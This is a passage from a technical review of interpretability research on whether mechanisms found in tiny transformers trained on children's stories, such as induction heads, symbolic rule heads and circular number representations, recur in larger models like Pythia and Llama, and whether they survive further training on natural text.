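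They also trained the model at ten times that learning rate, which is too high for the guarantee to cover even one step. The similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen to 5.35 from 8.00, the value for random guessing among 3,000 words. Im and colleagues conclude that the theory remains informative well beyond the early stage. But at that loss the model was still as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 210 words, so the experiment provides little evidence about a story model that has learned to write.

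The test on Pythia-1.4B was less direct. Pythia has MLPs and several heads per layer, and its 24 layers are too many for the theorem to apply at its text length of 2,048 tokens. The team couldn't read links between tokens from its weights, so they ran each token through the model by itself and recorded which tokens had similar activations in each layer. They then compared these similarities with the ones predicted from 100,000 samples of web text.

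Early in training, the two agreed strongly in every layer. The attention weights also agreed, except in the first layer. The agreement weakened as training continued, starting in the earlier layers. Heads in a middle layer diverged from one another sooner than heads in an early or a late layer.

The same theory therefore describes the early training of both a small story model and a much larger model trained on natural text. But the experiment doesn't show that Pythia's particular training text shaped its weights. Pythia was trained on the Pile, while the predictions were computed from OpenWebText and, in a second test, from another collection of web pages. Much of the agreement could come from general features of English, such as nouns following articles. It would help to compute the predictions from TinyStories too and see whether they fit Pythia worse.

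### How much repetition induction heads need

The three statistics above are averages over a whole dataset, but induction depends on what repeats within a single text. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, 2022) had already found, in experiments on labelled images, that transformers learn to use examples in their input when the training data contains many rare classes and is bursty, meaning that the same items appear in clusters.

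Aoyama and colleagues asked the same question about language models. If a text contains the tokens A and B in sequence, two numbers describe how useful it is to remember the pair:

- Frequency, $F$, is the share of all tokens that are a second A after an earlier "A B".
- Reliability, $R$, is how often B follows that second A.

They generated texts of 64 tokens from the word-pair statistics of web pages, while fixing $F$ and $R$ at chosen values. They then trained 60 two-layer models with 50 million parameters, one for each combination. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was roughly

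$$R = 0.156 \times F^{-0.378}.$$

B needs to follow about 20 per cent of the time if half of all tokens are repeats of this kind, and about 89 per cent of the time if only 1 per cent are.

Reliability matters more than frequency for whether induction heads form. The model formed them with frequency $F = 0.1$ and reliability $R = 0.3$ but not with the two values swapped, although 3 per cent of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. When B rarely follows A again, copying B usually gives the wrong answer, however often A recurs.

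Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on artificial languages. When each word was independent of the one before, the prefix-matching test detected no induction heads, even with $F$ and $R$ both at 0.9, though other tests showed partial signs of induction. Two other properties of natural language mattered only near the boundary: a few words are very common while most are rare, and words fall into categories with similar uses. With $F = 0.1$ and $R = 0.3$, induction heads formed only when the artificial language had both of these properties and dependence between neighbouring words.

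Anyone could compute $F$ and $R$ for SimpleStories and the Pile before training a model. Stories should have high reliability, because names and objects recur. But formulaic text could make the numbers misleading, because they include pairs like "upon a", which a model can predict from the current word alone. A dataset could therefore have high reliability even if induction would do little to improve predictions. Using Baker and colleagues' rule to leave out common pairs would give a better comparison.

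The length of the texts also matters. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments with web text, longer texts made induction heads form after fewer training steps. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found the opposite in a very simple two-layer model, where the time needed grew with the square of the text's length. Their artificial task always has one correct item to find, so a longer text only adds distractions. In ordinary language, a longer text also adds useful repetition and gives the model more tokens to learn from at each step. Stories of about 200 words contain fewer distractions than longer texts, but also less repetition and fewer tokens per step.

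Aoyama and colleagues varied the amount of repetition at only one model size, so their results can't show whether a larger model needs less of it. Size doesn't seem to affect when induction heads form, but it does affect which layers they form in. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of small attention-only models and mostly in the first half of models with 24 or 40 layers.

### Adding repetition at four model sizes

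*Mechanistic Data Attribution* comes closer to testing the interaction, because the researchers changed the training text in the same way for Pythia models of four sizes. To estimate how much each training sample helped a particular head form, they first compared the weight change the sample would cause with the change that would strengthen the head.

The samples that most helped induction heads form were highly repetitive, including LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents), XML files full of matching tags, and meaningless text that repeats "Aczg". Blocking the model from learning from these samples, which made up at most a tenth of the data, delayed the heads or made them weaker for a while. Repeating the samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect.

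The models eventually reached similar induction scores whichever samples the researchers removed or repeated. The scores rose noticeably when the models learned from only 5 per cent of the samples during the period when the heads normally form. This suggests that repetition in ordinary text is enough to produce induction heads, and that the most repetitive samples mainly make them form sooner. Stories contain no LaTeX or XML, so induction heads may form later in models trained on them, but this alone probably wouldn't stop the heads from forming.

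In another experiment, the researchers asked a language model to describe the repetitive patterns in the most helpful samples and write programs that generate more text like them. They added this text during the period when induction heads form and measured the scores at the end of that period:

| Model | Score with original text | Score with added repetition | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | 0.053 |
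| Pythia-31M | 0.472 | 0.523 | 0.051 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.304 | 0.352 | 0.048 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.508 | 0.558 | 0.050 |

The gain from repetition is almost the same at every size. The interaction between the smallest and largest models is only −0.003, so the effects of size and repetition are essentially additive. The patterns all came from samples that had helped Pythia-14M. Patterns from Pythia-160M's own best samples raised its score only to 0.521, less than the Pythia-14M patterns did, so the tiny model was a good stand-in for one ten times its size when choosing patterns.

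This is direct evidence about size and text together, but over a limited range. The largest model has only 160 million parameters, and adding some repetitive text changes the training data much less than replacing the Pile with children's stories would.

### When a larger model takes a shortcut

For another mechanism, size and text do interact strongly. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. The correct next word after "cat dog cat, sun moon" is "sun", because the example follows the pattern ABA. After "cat dog dog, sun moon", it is "moon", because the pattern is ABB.

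A model could solve this task symbolically, by working out each token's role regardless of which token it is. To test for this, Li and Webb took the model's activations at the third token of the example, subtracted their average for one rule and added their average for the other. If the model represents the rule separately from the tokens, it should then give the other rule's answer. They measured how often this happened, called the flip rate, when a model first reached 95 per cent accuracy.

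Their main model has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. Its flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data was:

| Vocabulary | Number of rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 2 | 0% |
| 100 tokens | 2 | 5% |
| 500 tokens or more | 2 | Close to 100% |
| 100 tokens | 10 | 95% |

The ten rules used patterns of five tokens rather than three, so the last row differs in pattern length as well as in the number of rules.

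With the smaller vocabularies, the model first solved the task using statistics about the tokens and became symbolic only after much more training. It also relied on individual tokens when each token always played the same role. With a vocabulary of 100, restricting each token to role A or role B in training reduced the flip rate from 98 per cent to almost zero. The model failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, but with larger vocabularies it still answered correctly.

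Li and Webb then trained a model with two layers and 0.53 million parameters on the 50-token vocabulary. Its flip rate was 96.2 per cent when it first became accurate, compared with zero for the model with 85.9 million parameters. The larger model became accurate much sooner, but its flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps as it had needed to become accurate. Li and Webb suggest that the small model had too little capacity for the statistical shortcut.

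They didn't test the small model with a larger vocabulary, but their results still imply a large interaction between model size and vocabulary size. With 50 tokens, the larger model's flip rate is 96 points below the small model's. With 500 or more, the larger model's rate is close to 100 per cent, so it can't be far below the small model's. The larger vocabulary must therefore change the gap by roughly 96 points or more, assuming the small model can learn the task there at all. This applies when each model first becomes accurate. The gap shrinks with further training, as the larger model becomes symbolic too.

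A small model can therefore have a mechanism that a larger one lacks at the same accuracy, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the mechanism disappears as models grow. Comparing models only at equal accuracy would hide this mistake, because the larger model reaches that accuracy earlier in training, but later checkpoints would reveal it.

These results are only indirect evidence about story models, because the training data contained no language. Story models also have vocabularies of several thousand tokens, well above the range where the shortcut appeared. Repeated roles could still matter, for example if the same few names nearly always belong to the main character. Li and Webb's models also developed only the heads that work out a rule, not the further heads that large language models use to apply it.

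To test whether the effect of training text on induction heads depends on model size, researchers could train the 3M two-layer design and a much larger model on both SimpleStories and the Pile. Every run would need the same tokenizer and number of training tokens, and each model would need several seeds. The 3M models would take very little compute, and training them on stories would already show whether simple text prevents induction heads from forming in a model of a size that can form them on the Pile.

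## When does simplified text produce a mechanism that larger models lack?

A tiny story model can have a mechanism that larger models lack. A researcher may find a mechanism in a story model, then search Pythia for its counterpart (any part or set of parts, anywhere in the model, that does the same computation) and find none. There are three likely reasons.

| Reason | Example | Evidence for it |
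|---|---|---|
| Corpus quirk: the mechanism reflects an oddity of the story dataset | Starting almost every text with "once" | It disappears when the same design learns from stories without the oddity, and a larger model trained on the odd stories has it too |
| Rare use: larger models have the mechanism but seldom need it | A neuron for the moral of a story | Some part of the larger model responds to the same passages, and ablating it harms predictions there but hardly anywhere else |
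| Narrow task: the mechanism solves a simplified task by a route that natural text would not reward | Looking for any word on a fixed list of codewords, as the heads in Xu's seed s42 may do | It disappears when the training task becomes more varied, and larger models do the task in different steps |

A single finding can have more than one of these causes. The evidence below is mostly indirect, because nobody seems to have systematically searched larger models for a mechanism found in a story model.

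### What TinyStories leaves in the weights

A comparison by Finke and colleagues gives the clearest examples of corpus quirks. They trained two one-layer models with 8 million parameters, one on TinyStories and one on SimpleStories, and computed each model's bigram table of links between tokens. They then sorted the 10,000 strongest links in each table into links between pieces of one word, links between whole words, and others.

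| | TinyStories model | SimpleStories model |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest link | Start of text to "once" | "anx" to "iety" |
| Make-up of the strongest links | Of the top 100, about 80% word pieces, 10% word pairs and 10% stray characters | Of ten examples from the top 100, nine word pieces and one word pair |
| Examples of word pairs | "ran to", "decided to" | "want to" |

The link from "once" to "upon" ranks about 70th in the TinyStories model, and many other word pairs are in the top 1,000. Finke and colleagues picked the examples by hand but call them representative.

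The link from the start of the text to "once" comes from the TinyStories corpus, where most stories contain "once upon a time". Openings in SimpleStories vary. The models trained on the two corpora have the same size and design, so size can't explain the difference. The theory that early weights follow word counts predicts the same link in a larger model trained on TinyStories, but nobody has published that check. A web-trained model can presumably complete "once upon a" too, but its training data wouldn't teach it to predict "once" at the start of every text.

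Stray characters such as "œ" and "€" make up 6 to 10 per cent of the TinyStories model's strongest links. Finke and colleagues suspect an encoding error. A common one turns a curly opening quotation mark into "â€œ", which contains both characters. Web pages contain this error too, so a larger model may have learned similar links that are not among its strongest. It could therefore use such links rarely rather than lack them.

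Some links result from the tokenizer rather than from the stories or the model's size. Both models have strong links from "complet" to an ending because their tokenizers split words such as "completely". A model whose vocabulary includes the whole word doesn't need that link. Pythia's vocabulary is much larger than that of the SimpleStories models, so it will lack many of their links between word pieces.

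### A feature for "Lily"

An apparent quirk can also come from the tool used to find features. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on a four-layer TinyStories model. With a dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to female words in general, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", because each name now had its own feature.

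A researcher who saw only the larger dictionary might report that story models have a special feature for "Lily" and then fail to find one in Pythia. The name's frequency in the stories probably helps explain why it gets a feature, but both dictionaries were trained on the same model. Another design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, kept the general feature alongside the specific ones even with 25,000 features. A fair search of a larger model would therefore try several dictionary sizes and look for general features that include the specific one.

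### Heroes and morals

The neurons for a hero's introduction in TinyStories-1M and for a lesson learned in the *Sparse Transformer* are plausible examples of features that a larger model would rarely use. Natural text includes novels and fables, so similar features would help a larger model, but far less often than they help a model trained only on stories.

However, the labels may overstate what the neurons detect. The phrase "a little girl named" appears in 16.5 per cent of TinyStories stories and "a little boy named" in 5.8 per cent, so a neuron that only responded to names after "named" would often look like a neuron for heroes. A researcher could tell the two apart by using openings that introduce the hero differently, such as "Mia woke up early", and sentences that name a minor character later.

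Larger models do have parts that respond to stories. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*. They used short passages from 18 genres, each with three ratings from 1 to 5 for how much it focuses on characters, presents a sequence of events and builds a world that readers can imagine. A passage's narrativity is the average of its three ratings.

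They selected the attention heads, neurons and sparse-autoencoder features whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity, then ablated them on passages they hadn't used to select them. If these parts are especially important for stories, ablating them should raise the loss more on passages with higher narrativity. The table shows the correlation between narrativity and the rise in loss.

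| Parts ablated | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Neurons | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Features | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Ablating the same number of random parts gave correlations close to zero. Ablating the selected features also made the text that Gemma and Llama generated less like a story, and harmed story completion more than ablating random features did. It did not cause comparable harm on a test of elementary science.

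This is good evidence that larger models have parts specialised for narrative text, but not that they have features for heroes or morals. Many of the selected features seem to track grammar. One Gemma feature had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, and its automatic description is "punctuation and sentence endings". Stories may have more short sentences than explanations, which would help explain the correlation.

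The method could also miss the features in question, because Liu and colleagues averaged each part's activity over a whole passage. A feature that responds only to the hero's first mention, or only to the last sentence, would hardly affect that average. A better search would mark those positions in a set of stories and look for features that are active there but not at similar positions in news reports.

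The ablation test would also have to use stories. Suppose ablating a feature raises the loss by 0.5 at the end of moral tales, and such endings make up one in 100,000 tokens of natural text. The average loss on natural text would rise by only 0.000005, and the feature would appear to have no effect.

### Learning from examples by gradient descent

Artificial tasks test the narrow-task explanation most clearly, because researchers know exactly what the training rewards. One much-discussed case is how transformers learn from examples in a prompt. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald and colleagues (2022) proposed that the model in effect trains a small inner model on the examples while processing the prompt. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

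Suppose the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and the inner model predicts $y$ by multiplying $x$ by a matrix $W$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - W x_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

For a new input $x$, the prediction therefore changes by

$$\Delta W\,x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - W x_i)\,(x_i^\top x).$$

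An attention head can compute this sum if it leaves out the exponentials in the usual attention formula. The new input serves as the query, each $x_i$ as a key, and each error $y_i - W x_i$ as a value.

For example, let the prompt contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), let $W$ start at zero, and let the step size be 0.4. For the new input 3, the head computes $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$. This is correct if the rule is to double the input, although the head's own weights haven't changed.

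Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single layer of this simplified attention can carry out one such step, and that attention-only transformers learn weights that match the construction. The mechanism therefore exists in their toy models, but these results don't establish whether it occurs in language models.

### The challenge from LLaMA-7B

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the toy experiments don't settle whether language models learn in context by gradient descent. The toy models were trained only on lists of inputs and outputs from the kind of task used to test them, while language models are trained on ordinary text and become able to learn from examples without being trained specifically to do so. A method that suits lists of number pairs may be of little use for predicting the text of a news article.

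Some of their evidence comes from the weights of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. The construction would require more than 99.99 per cent of the query and key weights to be zero, but far fewer of the real weights are even near zero. This is a weak objection, because a model could do the same computation along rotated directions, which would leave few zeros in its weights. McCann's comparison of Pythia-70M seeds shows that similar features can easily end up along different directions.

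The effect of example order is better evidence. The sum in the formula above doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but LLaMA-7B's predictions do. Across ten orderings of eight examples, its predictions varied more than those of models trained on the same examples, even with training methods that process examples one after another.

Shen and colleagues also compared the model's outputs on four text-classification datasets after either putting up to eight examples in the prompt or training the model on the same examples. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between these two methods than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. Training on eight examples gave accuracies of 36 to 49 per cent. It took 512 examples to reach 65 to 75 per cent, which is comparable to the model's accuracy with a few examples in the prompt.

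These results are strong evidence against the claim that learning from a prompt is equivalent to training the whole model on it, but weaker evidence against the claim that it is equivalent to training an inner model made up of some of the weights. Shen and colleagues couldn't search every possible subset of weights, so they tested the second claim by training only one value matrix, in a middle or deep layer. They therefore call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

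They suggest that the model recognises the task and applies what it learned about it in training, which fits the function-vector heads in Pythia. A model trained on thousands of reviews doesn't need to learn what a positive review is from four examples.

Even on the toy task, a model's size may affect which method it uses. According to Shen and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues found gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved more as if they solved the regression problem exactly. But von Oswald and colleagues argued that larger toy models also use gradient descent, after transforming the data. Tiny story models at least avoid the main objection to these toy models, because they learn by predicting text, as larger language models do.

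### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, the total starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, as on a clock. Small networks trained on this task often place numbers on a circle, so that adding becomes rotating. On a circle of 12 months, August is at 240 degrees and six months are a turn of 180 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or February. A network can compute the rotation with identities such as

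$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The random starting weights determine which frequencies the network uses, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). Two runs can therefore look different while using the same method. Other small transformers use a different method, which researchers call "Pizza" to distinguish it from the rotation-based "Clock" method.

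Nothing in ordinary text obviously rewards modular addition, so this looks like a mechanism confined to toy models. But part of it recurs in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98 per cent correctly. All three models represent a number $a$ approximately as

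$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]_{T=2,5,10,100},$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix. The number itself gives a straight line, and each period $T$ adds a circle. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. The period 10 tracks the last digit and the period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark put one number's activation into a prompt containing another number and measured how much the first sum's answer rose in score. The full activation raised it by 8.34. The nine-part helix alone raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions that best summarise the activations and 3.09 for a polynomial. Addition then proceeds in steps:

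1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both numbers' helices to the last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the score of the answer.

They couldn't isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices in the second step. They suspect the MLPs use the identity above, but they would need to observe that computation to show that the toy mechanism recurs. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. So despite strong evidence for shared circular representations, the evidence for a shared method of combining them is incomplete.

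The form of the training data matters even for models trained only on arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the tokenizer determines whether circles emerge in models trained from scratch on addition. If the answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, which leads to circles. If the answer is one token, several strategies work, and the representations depend on the optimiser.

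### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't use the toy mechanism of rotating a circle to answer calendar questions, even though months repeat every 12 and the model represents them on a circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February.

They found the directions in the activations that carry the sum and swapped their values between prompts. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a question about months into a sum, the model never answered with a month, and it gave the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. The model also distinguished 9 from 21 at this point, although both lead to September. A rotation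 with period 12 would have made them identical.

In one MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the total, do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The circular representation of the answer appears at the end of the prompt only several layers after the model has combined the inputs. Llama-3.1-8B also failed when asked explicitly for arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

The larger model's circle of months has a counterpart in the toy model, but the computation that uses the circle in the toy model doesn't produce the larger model's answers. The similar representations could easily have led someone to conclude that the two models share a mechanism. One explanation for the difference is that ordinary addition is useful for many tasks in natural text, so a larger model can reuse it for the calendar, while a toy model trained on a single modulus doesn't need to learn anything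 more general.

### Would understanding a one-layer story model explain GPT-4?

Researchers disagree about how much they would learn by fully explaining the one-layer TinyStories model with 21 million parameters. Sceptics think that simple rules and memorised phrases could predict children's stories about as well as this model does. If they are right, a full explanation would be a long list of word associations, with no intermediate steps of reasoning. It would not show how GPT-4 goes beyond such associations, which is what people most want to understand about it.

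The model's writing partly supports the sceptics. In one of Eldan and Li's prompts, a mean-looking man wants to take Katie's cat. Katie offers to "give it back to the cat" in the one-layer model's continuation, while in the two-layer model's she defends the cat until the man apologises. GPT-4 graded the two continuations 3 and 8 out of 10 for consistency. But the one-layer model scored higher on the prompt about Lucy and the ladder, 7 against 4, so a few examples can't show how much the second layer adds.

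Supporters reply that nobody has yet turned even this model into readable code, with lookup tables where necessary. Doing so would test whether interpretability methods can explain a model completely, and whether the explanation is much shorter than the weights. They also question whether GPT-4 is different in kind. It may also be mostly a huge collection of heuristics, and if so, learning to find, describe and organise heuristics in a small model would be directly useful.

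Research on arithmetic supports parts of both positions. Nikankin and colleagues, cited by Kantamneni and Tegmark, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" spread over specific neurons. If so, heuristics matter even on a task that a simple algorithm can solve. But GPT-J computes a sum in one group of layers and reads it out in another, and Llama computes its sum before converting it to a month. A one-layer model has no later layer for the second step, so it can't show how a larger model chains steps together.

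The sceptics are therefore right about what the one-layer model can contain, but explaining it would still be a serious test of the methods, as the supporters argue. Some researchers prefer models with three or four layers, which have at least one middle layer and could contain small circuits. One layer is enough to test whether an explanation can be complete, but learning about mechanisms in larger models requires at least enough layers for those mechanisms to form.

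### Warning signs

Several signs suggest that a mechanism in a story model may not have a counterpart in larger models:

- The mechanism produces a stock phrase, a common name or an encoding error. Counting these in both training datasets takes little effort and should come before any search of a larger model.
- It disappears when the same design learns from a different set of stories. Training a small model on TinyStories and another on SimpleStories is a cheap way to check.
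- It depends on how the tokenizer splits words, or appears with only one size of feature dictionary.
- The training task always has the same format or takes its answers from a short fixed list. Varying these will show whether the model has learned something more general.
- The evidence for a match is a similar representation, such as a circle, without an intervention that tests how the model uses it.

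None of these signs proves that a counterpart is missing, because the search may have used the wrong text. For example, if one text in 10,000 in a sample of web pages is a children's story, 20 random texts have only a 0.2 per cent chance of including one. A researcher would need about 30,000 texts for a 95 per cent chance.

The tools can also miss features that are present. Even on the *Sparse Transformer*, a sparse autoencoder matched the known features poorly. Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism missing from a simplified model built to imitate a larger one may still exist in the larger one, because the two can produce the same output in different ways. Inferring a mechanism's absence from a tiny story model is even less safe, because the tiny model doesn't imitate a particular larger model.

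If a search of the larger model doesn't find the story model's mechanism, researchers can test the same search on a mechanism the larger model is known to have, such as induction. If the search misses that too, its failure to find the story model's mechanism is little evidence that the larger model lacks it. Even a search that passes this test can miss a counterpart that is rare or spread over many parts, so it can't prove that there is none.

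## Do mechanisms learned on synthetic text survive training on natural text?

At least one mechanism can survive a change of training text. In a model with 127 million parameters, an induction circuit formed in a first stage of training stayed in the same heads through a second stage, even though researchers had replaced the tokenizer and reset the embeddings. But that model was trained on web pages. Nobody seems to have published a study of which mechanisms remain when a model trained on TinyStories or SimpleStories is trained further on natural text, so the evidence about story models is indirect.

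### How a transfer experiment works

A transfer experiment has four steps:

1. Train a model, called the donor, on the first source.
2. Keep some of its weights and reset the rest to random values.
3. Train the result on natural text, alongside a baseline that starts with random weights throughout.
4. Compare the two, then repeat with other weights kept.

Researchers call the first stage, training on synthetic text, pre-pretraining because it comes before the usual pretraining. If the synthetic and natural text have different vocabularies, they have to reset the embeddings and unembedding, so any remaining benefit must come from the layers in between.

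A transfer experiment gives stronger evidence than finding similar-looking heads in a story model and in Pythia, because those heads could attend to the same positions and still do different things. Researchers in the experiment control which weights the model starts with when it trains on natural text. If resetting six heads removes the benefit of the earlier training and resetting six others doesn't, the benefit depended on the first six.

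However, the experiment can't show what happens in models that had no first stage on stories, such as Pythia. A circuit might survive only because it was already there, and a model trained on natural text from the start might solve the same problem another way. The size of the donor's benefit can also be a misleading measure of whether a mechanism survived. A donor can help because its weights are easier to train from, and its advantage can disappear because the baseline has learned the same mechanism.

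### Training on cellular automata first

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (March 2026), Lee, Han and colleagues first trained models on data that contains no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the cells around it. Their grid was 12 by 12, with ten possible states per cell, and a small neural network with random weights set the rule for each change. Every two-by-two patch became one of 10,000 tokens, and successive grids formed a sequence. Each sequence had its own rule, so a model could predict the next grid well only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. The team discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because these were too regular.

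They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 164 million of these tokens, reset the embeddings and unembedding, and continued training on ordinary data. The table shows perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 14 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 14 tokens.

| First stage | Web text (OpenWebText) | Mathematics (OpenWebMath) | Code (CodeParrot) |
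|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Bracket language | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Other web text (C4) | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |

Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the donor before the second stage to find out which weights mattered. Resetting the attention weights hurt performance the most, on both web text and code. On OpenWebText, keeping the MLP and layer-normalisation weights gave worse results than resetting them. The team suggests that these weights had stored statistics specific to the automata, which interfered with learning language. On code, keeping them made almost no difference.

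The donors also had 22 times as many induction-like heads as models with random weights. The team counted a head as induction-like if its prefix-matching score was higher than those of 99 per cent of the heads in the random models. About 1 per cent of the random models' heads therefore pass, so about 22 per cent of the donors' heads do, or roughly 170 out of 768. Xu found only three strong induction heads in Pythia-1B, so most of these 170 are probably much weaker than the induction heads in other studies. The team also counted them before the second stage of training, so the count isn't evidence that they survived it.

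Training on automata first had a lasting effect on the attention layers. After training on language, models that had started with automata attended to nearby tokens in early layers and more distant ones in later layers, while models trained only on language did the opposite.

### How much depends on the starting weights

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated the automata experiment with a 400-million-parameter model and found a 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity. They then reduced the standard deviation of the initial embeddings from 1 to 0.02. This alone improved the baseline by 9.0 per cent, and training on automata first no longer gave any advantage.

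Lee and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of explanation by testing two other ways of choosing starting weights. These gave perplexities of 17.77 and 17.81, compared with 17.83 for the ordinary baseline and 16.32 for the automata. But neither control seems to have changed the scale of the embeddings. The attention weights may therefore have helped partly by compensating for a poor start, so the finding about them needs repeating with the better setting.

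The benefit sometimes remains even with good starting weights. In models with 336 million parameters, Stern and colleagues found that training first on either automata or brackets helped when only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text followed. With a billion tokens, the advantage was gone. When total compute was fixed, splitting it between synthetic and natural text never gave a lower loss on natural text than using all of it on natural text.

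Stern and colleagues also tracked how well models still predicted the first source after the switch. The loss on automata, brackets and code began to rise immediately, but mixing 5 per cent of the same data into every batch prevented this. They conclude that natural text gradually overwrites what models learned in the first stage. That may be right, but a model can get worse at predicting a source and still keep a mechanism it learned there. For example, a model trained on stories and then on web pages would soon stop predicting "once" at the start of every text, but its induction heads might be unaffected. Researchers have to test the mechanism itself to find out whether it survived.

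### Taking an induction circuit apart

In *What Survives the Reset* (November 2026), Fittschen, Messner and colleagues tested the mechanism. They trained donor models on five corpora, using a Llama design with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They then reset the embeddings and unembedding, trained a new tokenizer and continued training the models on English web pages, so even the donors trained on English had to learn new tokens.

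| Donor's training text | Induction heads in the donor? | Largest reduction in perplexity after 10 million words of English |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages | Yes | 45% |
| Turkish web pages | Yes | 37% |
| German web pages | Yes | 35% |
| English with each word replaced by its part of speech | Yes | 20% |
| Shuffle-Dyck, a language of brackets that may cross | No | 11% |

Since Turkish and German donors helped nearly as much as English ones, most of the benefit can't come from knowledge of English. The timing of the benefit suggests that it comes from induction. In longer runs, the English donor's advantage peaked at about 30 per cent, when only the model that started from that donor had induction heads. The advantage then shrank quickly between about 15 and 30 million words, as the baseline formed its own induction heads.

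The induction heads also stayed in the same places. Fittschen and colleagues ran the second stage three times from the same starting layers, changing the new embeddings, the tokenizer and the order of the data. When the starting layers were random, no induction head appeared in the same place in all three runs. With the English donor, three heads did, and with the part-of-speech donor, four did. All of these had already been induction heads in the donor.

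To test whether the circuit caused the benefit, the team either grafted chosen parts of the English donor into an otherwise random model or reset those parts in the donor and kept everything else. The table shows how much of the donor's benefit each model had after 30 million words of English. The six circuit heads are two previous-token heads and four induction heads.

| Parts of the donor | Benefit with only these parts grafted | Benefit left after resetting only these parts |
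|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| Six circuit heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads from the same layers | 37% | 28% |

The first layer and the six heads provide little benefit separately but most of it together. The reason is the first layer's MLP, which adds nearly the same vector at every position. Setting this MLP's output to zero reduced the main previous-token head's attention to the preceding token from 0.99 to 0.03, but replacing the output with its average made the head work perfectly again. So the head needs only a constant vector from the MLP, with no information about the text.

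### Why the circuit needs a constant

A previous-token head has to ignore what the tokens are and attend by position alone. Llama models encode position by rotating pairs of dimensions in each query and key, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed. If the queries and keys are otherwise the same everywhere, the match between two tokens depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between them:

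$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_p A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p).$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the speed of pair $p$, $A_p$ is its strength and $\varphi_p$ is a fixed angle between query and key. Setting $\varphi_p = \theta_p$ makes a pair's contribution largest at $\Delta = 1$, the previous token. Fast pairs do this well because they change a lot from one position to the next. Slow pairs hardly change over short distances, so they can subtract a nearly constant amount. If that amount equals the fast pairs' total at $\Delta = 2$, then

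$$\ell(\Delta) \approx \ell_{\text{fast}}(\Delta) - \ell_{\text{fast}}(2),$$

which is positive one token back, zero two tokens back and negative beyond that.

Fittschen and colleagues used this to build the whole circuit by hand inside a random model:

1. Three heads in the first layer copy the identity of the current token.
2. The first MLP writes the constant.
3. Two previous-token heads use the constant to attend one token back.
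4. Four induction heads then match and copy tokens in the usual way.

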